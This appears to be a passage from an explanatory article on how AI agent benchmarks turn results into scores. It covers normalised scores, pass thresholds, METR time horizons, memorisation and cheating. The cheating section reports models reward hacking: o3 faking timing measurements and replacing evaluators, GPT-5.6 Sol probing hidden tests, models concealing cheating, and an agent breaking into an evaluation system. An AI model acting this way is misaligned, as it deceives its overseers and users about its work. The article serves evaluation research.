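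AIRS-Bench has no starting solution, so its lower point is the result of the worst agent tested. Suppose the worst agent reaches 50% accuracy on a task and the published result is 90%. An agent with 80% accuracy then scores 0.57 on the benchmark's logarithmic scale. If the researchers add an agent that reaches only 10%, the 80% agent's score rises to 0.68, although its work hasn't changed. RE-Bench avoids this problem because neither of its fixed points depends on which agents are tested.

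A normalised score exaggerates small differences when the starting and reference scores are close together, because the formula divides by the gap between them. In *RSI Arena* (2026), agents train a base language model, and their results are scored as a fraction of the gap between that model and a finished one from NVIDIA. *RSI Arena* leaves out four of its 16 capability benchmarks because NVIDIA's model doesn't lead by more than ten points on them. If it led by only one point on a benchmark, a two-point gain from luck would count as twice the whole improvement from the base model to NVIDIA's.

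### What the criterion rewards

An agent earns a high score on RE-Bench by repeatedly improving a number that someone else has chosen. It can try a change, measure the result, keep the change if it helps and try another. This is a large part of real work on training speed and model quality, so RE-Bench tests that work well. An agent gets no credit for noticing that the number is the wrong one to improve, or for a discovery that doesn't raise the score.

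The starting solution also gives a RE-Bench agent a working experiment at the outset, so the score mostly reflects how much the agent can improve it. On AIRS-Bench, agents receive no starting code, and more than 40% of runs produced no valid result. Lupidi and colleagues count those runs as 0, so their average partly measures whether an agent can get an experiment working.

How evaluators divide a time budget can also change the score. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) assumes 32 hours per task, split into 16 two-hour attempts, and counts the best one. Google actually ran each task 24 times, repeatedly drew samples of 16 runs and took the highest score in each sample. An agent that failed 15 times and scored 1.3 once would get 1.3, so this method favours an agent that occasionally does very well over one that does fairly well every time.

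Taking the best attempt is fair when the agent can see its own scores, because anyone using it could also keep only the best attempt. In the Scaling Law Experiment, neither the agent nor its user could tell which attempt was best, so Google averages the attempts on that task. It also leaves out the chatbot and Rust tasks, which need internet access. Google's "RE-Bench average" therefore combines the best results on four tasks with an average result on a fifth, and another evaluator's RE-Bench average may measure something different.

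RE-Bench, like MLE-bench, gives an unwieldy solution the same score as a simple one if both reach the same measured result. On MLRC-Bench, Zhang and colleagues recorded running time and lines of code alongside the main score, and found that agents' programs became slower and longer as the agents kept revising them, without a matching gain in performance. A slower program would score worse on a RE-Bench task that measures speed, but the extra complexity would not affect the score on a task that measures loss.

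Because the score has no pass mark, it can keep rising when other measures are close to their maximum. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a page of results from METR's runs, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a success rate of 97% when METR counts each run as a pass or a fail. A better model could barely raise that rate, but a normalised score could still show that the model writes faster programs.

### How one task can carry an average

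An average gives equal weight to the same gain on any task. Scores on tasks that measure a percentage have a ceiling, since an agent can't solve more than 100% of the problems. Scores that use a logarithm have no ceiling, so one extraordinary result can outweigh all the others in the average.

On a task scored by loss, with a starting loss of 5.5 and a reference loss of 2.5, an agent that somehow reached 1.51 would score 4.32. If it scored 0.5 on each of the other six tasks, its average would be 1.05, so it would appear to match the reference solutions overall despite falling well short of them on six of the seven tasks.

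The MLRC-Bench results include cases of this in both directions. The table gives the five models' scores on three of the seven tasks, then the average and the median (the middle score) over all seven. In the unlearning task, the agent has to make a trained model forget certain data without damaging its other knowledge.

| Model | Rainfall | Hidden triggers | Unlearning | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
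| Gemini 2.0 Pro, early version | 43.1 | 12.9 | 5.6 | 9.3 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.5 | 11.5 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 47.5 | 10.4 | −18.0 | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| o3-mini | 25.1 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.6 | 39.9 | −94.7 | −5.2 | 3.0 |

Gemini's average of 9.3 comes mainly from the rainfall task and would be 3.7 without it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that agents do well on rainfall because similar solutions are easy to find online, so the average may depend most on the task that requires the least new research.

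Claude was either the worst of these models or nearly the best, depending on how much one very bad result should count. It has the worst average, although it had the best score, or shared it, on four of the seven tasks. Its solution to the unlearning task treated forgetting and remembering as separate goals and badly damaged the model. Without that task, Claude would average 9.7 and Gemini 9.9. By median, Claude comes second.

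Google's RE-Bench results have a milder form of the same weakness. Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as the earlier Gemini 2.5 models on three of the five tasks and roughly doubled their scores on the other two, Optimize LLM Foundry and the Scaling Law Experiment. The average rose because of those two tasks, so the rise doesn't show a general improvement at research engineering.

Evaluators can limit the influence of one task by capping scores, but then they lose information about the best agents. An *OWE-Bench* task about page layout divides an agent's saving by 0.40 and caps the result at 1, so savings of 40% and 60% score the same. Attempts that reach this cap count as tied when the researchers pick the best one, even if one saved more than another.

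*RSI Arena* instead uses the median, which is little affected by lucky or disastrous results but also hides exceptional ability on a single task. That ability might matter to an evaluator looking for early signs of automated AI research, since an agent that is extremely good at speeding up training code could be important even if it is mediocre at everything else.

Publishing every task's score, as Google did in a chart for Gemini 3 Pro, avoids having to choose what to report. The model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro gives only the average and the LLM Foundry result. If Google DeepMind used the same five tasks again, the rise in the average from 1.04 to 1.27 means a total gain of 1.15 points across the tasks, which could have come from small gains on all five or a large gain on one.

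## What changes when partial credit is turned into pass or fail?

PaperBench and RE-Bench give graded scores, so calculating a success rate from them requires choosing a passing score. A different passing score can reverse the ranking of two agents even though their work stays the same.

Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks, each scored from 0 to 1. Agent A scores 0.6 on every task. Agent B scores 1.0 on five tasks and 0 on the other five.

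| Scoring rule | Agent A | Agent B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.60 | 0.50 | A |
| Pass at 0.5 or above | 100% | 50% | A |
| Pass at 0.7 or above | 0% | 50% | B |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers A's pass rate from 100% to 0%. B's pass rate doesn't change, because none of its scores lie between the two thresholds.

If you plot an agent's pass rate at every threshold from 0 to 1, the area under the line equals its average score. A's line stays at 100% up to 0.6 and then drops to zero, so its area is 0.6. B's line is flat at 50%, so its area is 0.5. The average therefore takes every threshold into account, while a published pass rate is the height of the line at just one.

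Which agent is more useful depends on what an incomplete solution is worth. If each of the ten tasks is to speed up a program, and 0.6 means 60% of the possible time saving, all of A's work is usable. If each task is to repair a program, and 0.6 means that six out of ten tests pass, A may not have repaired any of them. A threshold makes most sense when the work becomes useful at some point on the scale. Many tasks have no such point, but the evaluator still has to choose a threshold.

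### How METR sets its thresholds

METR converts scores to pass or fail because it calculates an agent's time horizon from success rates. Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks from three collections. The 66 SWAA tasks, such as picking out which of four files probably contains a password, take a person a few seconds and are naturally pass or fail. The 97 software tasks from HCAST take people between a minute and 30 hours, and scoring code grades some of them on a continuous scale. The seven RE-Bench tasks all have continuous scores.

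On HCAST, an agent passes a task if it reaches the target score that METR gave to the people who attempted it. One eight-hour task is to rewrite a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times as fast. An agent that makes the tool 25 times as fast fails, just like one that changes nothing.

The HCAST threshold affects an agent's time horizon by determining which of the agent's attempts pass and which human attempts count towards the task's length. METR calculates that length only from the times of people who succeed. With a stricter threshold, more agents would fail, but people would also need longer to succeed, so METR would rate the task as longer. Failing a longer task lowers an agent's time horizon less, so the two effects partly cancel.

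RE-Bench has no such compensation, because METR rates every task at eight hours regardless of the threshold. The threshold is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours, so some of them must have scored below it. A single very high score can raise the threshold above what most of them scored. If five people scored 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.3, the average would be 0.5 and four of the five would fail.

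Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that access to AI tools may also have raised these people's scores. On HCAST, METR discarded attempts in which people used tools that the rules didn't allow. An agent may therefore need a better result to pass on RE-Bench than on HCAST, relative to what a person could do unaided.

Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the human participants, using the same method as for the models. It was about an hour and a half, although participants were paid for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low, partly because the payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up on hard tasks. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that a model with an eight-hour horizon matches what the study's participants achieved in eight hours.

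### From passes to a time horizon

Once every attempt is a pass or a fail, METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the length of the task:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p, the probability of success, is one half. If h is two hours and β is 1 (with natural logarithms), the agent should succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

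The time horizon therefore depends on two chosen thresholds, the score an attempt needs to pass and the required success rate, which is usually set at 50%. In the example, raising the required success rate to 80% would shorten the horizon from two hours to half an hour. Kwa and colleagues found that the real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

A success rate of 50% can also describe very different agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so it was partly like agent B.

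### What happened when METR kept the graded scores

Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis without converting the scores to pass or fail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon was then nearly two hours, about twice the 56 minutes that METR (2026) lists for it under pass/fail scoring.

The scoring rule may not account for the whole difference, because the graded test also used a slightly different version of the analysis, with somewhat different human data and different rules for deciding which attempts counted as successes. But the difference is large compared with the effect of some other changes. In January 2026, when METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and moved to new software for running the agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rose only from 56 minutes to 60. Some other models' horizons changed much more in that update, with GPT-5's rising by 55% and that of one version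 of GPT-4 falling by 57%.

Kwa and colleagues think the graded result is too generous. With graded scores, the horizon is the task length at which the agent averages 0.5, which they say is easier than matching human performance half the time. Suppose an agent scored 0.6 on every eight-hour task, while skilled people averaged 0.7. Its graded horizon would be more than eight hours, even though it never matched the human average.

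They also suspect that graded scoring exaggerates the rate of progress, because longer tasks are more likely to have continuous scores. An agent then gets credit for half-finished work mainly on long tasks, while most short ones still require complete success. Models that have begun to make headway on long tasks gain the most, which makes the trend steeper.

The first of these objections is convincing, but it is more about what a score of 0.5 means than about partial credit itself. If METR rescaled each task so that the average human result scored 0.5, an agent would have to match people on average to reach that score. METR would still need to cap very high scores, or one could make up for several poor ones.

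Graded scoring also extracts more information from RE-Bench, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. Under pass/fail scoring, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o both have a success rate of 0% on RE-Bench, although GPT-4o passed 30% of the HCAST tasks and GPT-3.5 only 1%. Stanford AIMS Lab lists ten models tied at zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears worse at RE-Bench than the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a success rate of 4% compared with 11%, but it did better on HCAST, with 58% compared with 46%. At rates this low, a few successful runs can determine the models' ranking.

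At least one conclusion held under both scoring rules. Kwa and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 model had a longer time horizon than the trend since 2019 would predict, with either pass-or-fail or graded scores.

### How steady progress can look like a jump

A pass rate changes only when scores cross the threshold. For example, the average score on a task might rise by 0.1 from one model to the next. Each model's scores vary around its average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the passing threshold is 0.7.

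| Model | Average score | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 16% |
| 4 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 84% |
| 6 | 0.9 | 98% |

Every model improves on the last by the same amount, but the pass rate rises by 2 percentage points from model 1 to model 2 and then by 14, 34 and 34 points in the next three steps. Someone who saw only the pass rates might report a long period without progress and then a breakthrough. The less an agent's scores vary between attempts, the sharper the jump. If the scores didn't vary at all, the pass rate would go straight from 0% to 100%.

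A similar jump occurs when an agent has to get many things right to pass. If a task has 20 steps and the agent completes each one independently with probability q, it completes the whole task with probability q²⁰. Raising q from 0.80 to 0.90 increases the pass rate from 1% to 12%, and raising it further to 0.99 increases the pass rate to 82%.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument about language models in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Other researchers had reported that some abilities, such as arithmetic with large numbers, seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. The three argued that many of these jumps came from metrics that gave no credit unless the whole answer was right. When they measured how close the models' answers were to the correct ones, the improvement looked much smoother.

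A sudden jump in the pass rate can still matter in practice. A company can't use a program that crashes on start-up, however few errors are left in it, so steady progress towards a working program may suddenly change what the company can delegate. But the jump doesn't mean that the underlying ability grew just as suddenly.

### The jump from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

Some of METR's pass rates changed greatly between two successive Anthropic models. By early 2026, METR's collection contained five RE-Bench tasks, and Opus 4.5 already passed one of them every time. METR published the pass rates on the other four in a March 2026 analysis.

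| RE-Bench task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | 0% | 100% |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | 25% | 100% |
| Scaling Law Experiment | 25% | 86% |
| Fix Embedding | 50% | 100% |

The pass rates don't show how much better the work was. Suppose that both models' scores on the Scaling Law Experiment follow bell curves with the same spread. A pass rate of 25% would put the average about 0.67 standard deviations below the threshold, and a rate of 86% would put it about 1.08 above, a rise of 1.75 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 0.1 on the normalised scale, the average gain would be less than 0.2. If it is 0.4, the gain would be 0.7, or 70% of the distance from the starting solution to the reference solution. The pass rates are also rough, because METR usually runs each model only about eight times per task.

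METR considered whether Opus 4.6 had seen the tasks before, since descriptions and solutions for all five are public. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in its own simple checks that the model had memorised them. METR notes that Opus 4.6 seems especially good at optimisation problems in general, and suspects the result mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect a model's time horizon.

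METR doesn't discuss the thresholds as a cause, but they would fit this explanation. If Opus 4.5's typical scores were a little below the human average on several tasks, a moderate improvement at optimisation would have put Opus 4.6 above all of those thresholds at once. Checking this would require the raw scores from the same runs.

These few tasks had a large effect on the headline figure. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes with all the tasks included. When METR left out the public tasks, about 15% of the collection, the horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Most models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. METR compared the two models' results on the public tasks and attributed the difference almost entirely to RE-Bench. Only 31 of the 228 tasks had ratings of eight hours or more, and five of those were RE-Bench tasks, so they strongly affected estimates of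 horizons around that length.

The effect on the apparent rate of progress is just as large. In January, METR estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 5 hours and 20 minutes, but it later corrected an error that had inflated recent models' horizons by varying amounts. With all the tasks included, Opus 4.6's horizon is therefore more than twice as long as Opus 4.5's. Without the public tasks, it is probably less than twice as long, assuming that removing them changes Opus 4.5's horizon no more than it changes most models'.

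*How to game the METR plot*, a critique published when METR released its Opus 4.5 result, had warned of this weakness. It argues that a model can get a longer horizon by passing a few of the long RE-Bench tasks, either by luck or because it was tuned too closely to particular tasks (overfitting). METR's checks are some evidence against overfitting in Opus 4.6, but luck is harder to rule out with so few long tasks. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5's horizon ran from under three hours to about twelve.

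### Other jumps in the time horizon

The curve that METR fits can also produce a lower headline figure from better results. In the same March analysis, METR changed Opus 4.6's data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from about 12 hours to 9.

This happens because the formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. Even a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. When METR removed those failures, the curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length, but the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Fitting other reasonable curves to the same passes and failures lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

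A sudden increase in the time horizon may also reflect how the tasks are spread across levels of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's pass/fail results for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for a model rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the data.

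Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but is close to METR's straight line elsewhere. A model that becomes good enough for the typical three-minute task is therefore nearly good enough for the typical half-hour task. They conclude that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially overall, but their result means that multiplying the horizon by the same factor doesn't always reflect the same improvement in ability.

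Anyone who claims that a model made a sudden gain should therefore show that the gain also appears in the graded scores, or in the pass rates at several thresholds. Similarly, when a pass rate stays at zero, agents may not be improving, or they may be improving steadily but not have reached the threshold yet.

### When pass or fail is the better choice

Binary scoring makes results easy to understand. Most readers know what it means for an agent to complete 60% of its tasks, but an average score of 0.6 means little to anyone who doesn't know the scale. On some tasks, such as recovering a password, partial completion has no value.

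A pass also gives very different tasks a common unit, as a Kaggle medal does. Multiple-choice questions about filenames and a training script timed in seconds can both be counted in passes. One extraordinary score can't dominate the overall result, because a program ten times as fast as the threshold requires still earns only one pass.

The clarity of a pass rate depends on the threshold, however. "As good as the average skilled person after eight hours" has a meaning outside the benchmark, even if it depends on who those people were and what tools they had. If an evaluator picks 0.7 because it seems reasonable, the pass rate looks just as clear but measures only how often the agent scored above 0.7.

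Partial credit shows progress while agents still fail nearly every task. It is also useful when each attempt is expensive, because a graded score gives more information than a pass or a fail. Evaluators don't have to defend one exact cut-off, although they still have to defend the scale.

Evaluators can also design grades that have a practical meaning. In a small experiment by Kwa and colleagues, both models and hired programmers attempted real issues from one of METR's codebases, and the code's maintainers graded each attempt on a four-step scale.

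| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Wrong, and needs a fundamental rewrite |
| 0.25 | Needs minor changes before anyone can merge it |
| 0.75 | Good enough to merge, with small complaints |
| 1 | Ready to merge as it is |

This scale has a natural threshold between 0.25 and 0.75, where the work becomes good enough to merge. It also distinguishes failed work that needs a small correction from failed work that someone has to redo. Maintainers' marks were fairly consistent, with correlations of 88% to 91% between markers, but contractors' marks were much less consistent, at 50% to 60%.

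Averaging the marks hides how many attempts met the threshold. On one issue, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.45 over five attempts, a total of 2.25. It could have reached that total with three attempts at 0.75 and two at 0, in which case three would be good enough to merge. It could also have reached it with two at 1, one at 0.25 and two at 0, in which case only two would be. If evaluators publish how many attempts received each mark, readers can calculate the average or apply their own threshold.

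## How can an agent meet the criterion without doing the task well?

A success criterion checks for signs that an agent has done the task, but the agent can sometimes produce those signs without doing the task well. It may pass because the task is badly designed, or because it remembered the answer, copied someone else's work, or interfered with the grader.

METR (2026) calls it cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using a strategy the task forbids. This is also called reward hacking, a term from reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding high scores. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that a model gets no reward for its score in an evaluation. METR takes the behaviour as evidence that the model learned to cheat in training, where cheating was rewarded.

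### Credit for doing nothing

Some requests in τ-bench are deliberately impossible, and an agent gets credit on them for doing nothing. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. To fix this, the designers would have to change what counts as success, for instance by requiring the agent to tell the customer why the request is impossible.

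SWE-bench's weakness is outcome validity, since wrong patches can pass its tests. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research that found 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong for this reason. That figure depends on how thoroughly the researchers looked for mistakes. When Yu and colleagues later wrote stricter tests, all of the top 30 agents changed rank.

An agent that does nothing gets no credit on SWE-bench, because the fail-to-pass tests still fail on the unchanged code. It also wins no medal on MLE-bench, meets no requirements on PaperBench and scores 0 on RE-Bench.

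Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular agent benchmarks and found flaws in outcome validity in seven and in task validity in seven. On SWE-Lancer, another software benchmark, an agent could score 100% without resolving any tasks. This doesn't mean that any published SWE-Lancer score is inflated.

### Remembered solutions

SWE-bench takes its tasks from public projects, so a model may have been trained on the original fix. In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI tested for this by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 could see the original fix and had 15 turns to adapt its questions. One model judged how much the answers revealed about the task, and another checked the strongest cases to make sure that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much in its questions.

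All three models reproduced details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the original fix for one task when given a short piece of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment from another task's code, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix, including the line numbers, from only the task's ID.

Memory of a project's code helps most when the tests require something that the task description leaves out. In one Django task, the tests expect a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the possibility that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1, and the model passed. A good programmer who had never seen that version would probably have chosen another name and failed.

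GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI had thought almost impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score. The best published score had risen by about as much in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. GPT-5.2 may have passed some of the 31 by guessing well, though, and memory may also have helped it on fair tasks.

OpenAI concludes that higher scores increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training. The evidence that models remember some solutions is strong, but the evidence for how much this raises their scores is weaker, because OpenAI doesn't estimate what the models would score if they didn't remember any solutions. A model that recalls a fix after 15 turns of questioning might not recall it while working on the task.

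Better tests can't catch memorised fixes, because a correctly remembered fix passes any fair test. The score still shows that the agent produced working code, but it is less informative about how the agent would do on a company's private code, which it can't have memorised. OpenAI's answer is to have experts write new tasks privately. It also ran its memory test on SWE-Bench Pro and found fewer and milder cases of memorisation, and no model produced a complete fix word for word.

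### Copied and invented work

The code for many papers is public, so an agent on PaperBench could copy it instead of writing its own. Copied code could earn the marks for the code leaves and, if it ran properly, most of the rest as well. The rules therefore forbid certain web sources for each paper. Starace and colleagues set the scores for 10 of 646 runs to zero because the agents had used forbidden sources.

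That is 1.5% of the runs. Even if each would otherwise have scored 50%, they would have raised the overall average by less than one point. But the rule doesn't cover code that a model remembers from training. The papers date from 2024, so a newer model may have read the authors' code in training and could reproduce it without visiting a blocked page.

An agent can also make up results. R&D World quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's tests and risks, as acknowledging cases of the model "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". PaperBench's fresh run guards against this, but a benchmark that graded only the agent's written report would not.

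On MLE-bench, a copied winning solution would produce the same predictions as an original one and earn the same medal. Chan and colleagues therefore compare agents' code with public solutions to the same competition and search the agents' logs for rule violations. Such checks can affect which system comes out ahead. Claude Code would have tied with PRAXIST if it had won medals in the five competitions where a cheating screen left it without a score.

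### Interference with the scoring code

RE-Bench lets agents run the scoring script as they work. This is realistic, because an engineer who wants to speed up a program also has to time it. But an agent can then raise its score by changing what the script measures instead of improving the program.

METR found many cases in which OpenAI's o3 met the criterion without doing the task well. Asked to write fast code for a graphics processor, o3 wrote a program that looked up the answer the scoring system had already calculated, instead of calculating it, and kept the system from measuring the true running time. The program therefore seemed to be correct and almost infinitely fast. On a task with programming contest problems, o3 replaced the evaluator with one that always reported success.

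The gain from such an exploit depends on the scoring rule. In the invented speed task, the starting program needs 100 seconds and the reference program needs 10. A false reading of 0.001 seconds would score 1.11 on plain time but 5 on log time. If the agent had honestly earned 0.3 on each of six other tasks, the false reading would raise its log-time average to 0.97, close to the reference solutions' score of 1. Under pass/fail scoring, the same exploit would add one pass in seven. On SWE-bench Verified, one false pass adds only 0.2 percentage points.

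o3 attempted reward hacking in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST. The rate on RE-Bench was more than 43 times as high, or about 30%, and on one RE-Bench task o3 did it in every run. METR suggests that it happened more often there because o3 could read the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to get around and may have given the model the idea. RE-Bench tasks are also harder, and METR used a different scaffold for them.

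METR left one RE-Bench task, Restricted Architecture MLM, out of these figures. In many runs, models used operations that the task forbids. The scoring code doesn't always detect these operations, and it often gave those runs very high scores. METR couldn't tell whether the models had broken the rule to get a better score or had forgotten it. Either way, a high score from such a run isn't evidence that the agent can do the task without the forbidden operations.

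On the Rust task, o3 often tried to read stored answers from the machine, but there were none. METR still counted these runs as reward hacking. Because many attempts to cheat fail, a model's cheating rate can be higher than the share of its scores that are inflated.

People rarely exploit the tasks in this way. METR pays its human participants more for better scores, but it knows of only one who exploited a task as the models do. It has occasionally caught people starting their timer late, which an agent cannot do.

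### How to count a run that cheated

METR normally counts a run like this as a failure. Terminal-Bench gives an attempt 0 if the agent exploited a loophole, for example by finding the solution online, and requires the full record of every passing attempt. It treats cheating separately from reward hacking. If it classes something as cheating, it takes down the whole submission and decides case by case whether the organisation can submit again.

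How an evaluator counts cheating runs can make a large difference on long tasks. Suppose an agent attempts a ten-hour task ten times, solving it honestly three times, failing honestly three times and cheating successfully four times. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating runs count as failures, 50% if the evaluator discards them and 70% if they count as successes. If the agent does equally well on other ten-hour tasks, its time horizon could be shorter than ten hours, about ten hours or longer.

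In June 2026, METR detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. On some tasks the model used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests, and on another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
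|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The longest estimate is about 24 times the shortest. When METR discarded the cheating runs, it had no data left for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so the confidence interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

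Counting cheating as failure is the most cautious choice, but it may underestimate the model, since an agent that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it anyway. Discarding runs with cheating would be fair if agents cheated equally often on tasks they could and couldn't solve, but they probably cheat more when they are stuck, so discarding would mostly remove runs that would have failed. Counting the runs as successes measures how often the agent can pass by any means, rather than the ability the tasks were built to test.

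METR's usual rule also affects how the model compares with its rivals. Under that rule, GPT-5.6 Sol has a time horizon of 11.3 hours, roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. That ranking reflects both the model's capability and how often METR caught it cheating. If the model cheated less, it might get a longer horizon without being any better at software.

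GPT-5.6 Sol is an extreme case, but cheating affects other models' results too. In early 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" on hard tasks. On the hardest tasks, 16% of successful runs involved cheating, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. If half of an agent's runs seemed to succeed and 16% of those involved cheating, its honest success rate would be 42%.

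### How evaluators find cheating

A rule for disqualifying runs works only if someone notices the runs that break it. On RE-Bench, METR looked for suspiciously high scores and then read those runs. It couldn't do this on HCAST, where many tasks are pass or fail and no score can exceed 1, so a pass from cheating looks like any other. METR instead had a language model search the records of the runs for suspicious behaviour, and people reviewed whatever the model flagged.

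METR compared the two methods on a set of RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Together, the methods found five real cases. The search for high scores missed two and the language model missed one, so there may have been others that both missed. METR warns that its counts could be significant underestimates.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had similar difficulties with its cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat in some of its runs. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems outside the task. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones, which AISI attributes to differences in how developers train them.

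Asking a model whether it cheated isn't a reliable check. AISI found that models didn't consistently admit to cheating and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Many also didn't mention the cheating in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down as it works. AISI therefore has people read the records for all the capability results it publishes. As far as it knows, no undetected cheating has affected those results.

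One of AISI's tasks was impossible because of a configuration error. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation system, which set off a security alert. Faulty tasks like this can distort a benchmark in both directions, because an honest agent fails them and any agent that passes has done something other than what the task describes. Anthropic advises evaluators to suspect the task when a strong model fails every one of many attempts. Evaluators have as much reason to be suspicious when a model unexpectedly passes such a task.

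Evaluators can try to prevent cheating with clearer instructions, but the results are mixed. METR added different instructions to one RE-Bench task, including a request not to cheat, and o3 still planned to reward hack in most of its runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs even when METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. In a one-week project that BlueDot published, o3 cheated in all ten runs on a similar task, but in three of ten when the instructions included a warning that cheating would lead to disqualification. That drop comes from a few runs of one model on one task.

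Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan published a comparison in December 2026, using 25 scenarios in 11 environments. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. These rates are for Gray Swan's scenarios and could be quite different on RE-Bench or SWE-bench. But because the gap is so wide, evaluators can't assume that undetected cheating raises every model's score by the same amount.

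NIST expects the problem to grow if more capable models find new ways to cheat, and it calls for shared methods of detecting and preventing cheating. It thinks AI systems could help by reading the records of runs and reporting how an agent solved a task, as well as whether it did.

### Good work that fails

An agent can also fail a task because it does better than the designers expected. Claude Opus 4.5 failed this way when it found a loophole in an airline's policy. The task came from τ2-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which a second model plays the customer.

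o3 exploited loopholes in a scoring script, which raised its score but left the user with a program that didn't work. Claude also used a loophole, in an airline's policy, but its solution helped the customer and was marked as a failure, so Claude wasn't pursuing a higher score rather than doing the task well.

Automatically disqualifying every unexpected solution would reject work like Claude's along with real exploits, so someone has to look at what the agent did and decide whether the person who set the task would accept it. Anthropic suggests that a task is good enough when two experts would independently reach the same verdict. This task may not meet that standard, but the designers could fix that by stating in it whether the agent may use gaps in the policy on a customer's behalf.

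## Why can a score on one benchmark not be converted into a score on another?

SWE-bench, MLE-bench, PaperBench and RE-Bench use different tasks and different success criteria, so a difference between two of their scores may come from either. Grading one hypothetical project by each benchmark's criterion helps show how much the criterion alone matters.

A power company has a program that forecasts the next day's electricity demand with an average error of 80 megawatts. The company gives two agents a research paper that describes a better method. It asks them to build the method into the program and make the forecasts as accurate as possible.

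Agent A builds half of the method, replaces the rest with something simpler and cuts the error to 42 megawatts, but its program crashes on the day the clocks go back because that day has 25 hours. Agent B builds the whole method and handles the 25-hour day, but it chooses poor settings and only cuts the error to 60 megawatts.

| Grading method | Question | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hidden tests, as on SWE-bench | Does the program pass every test? | 0 (passes 49) | 1 (passes 50) |
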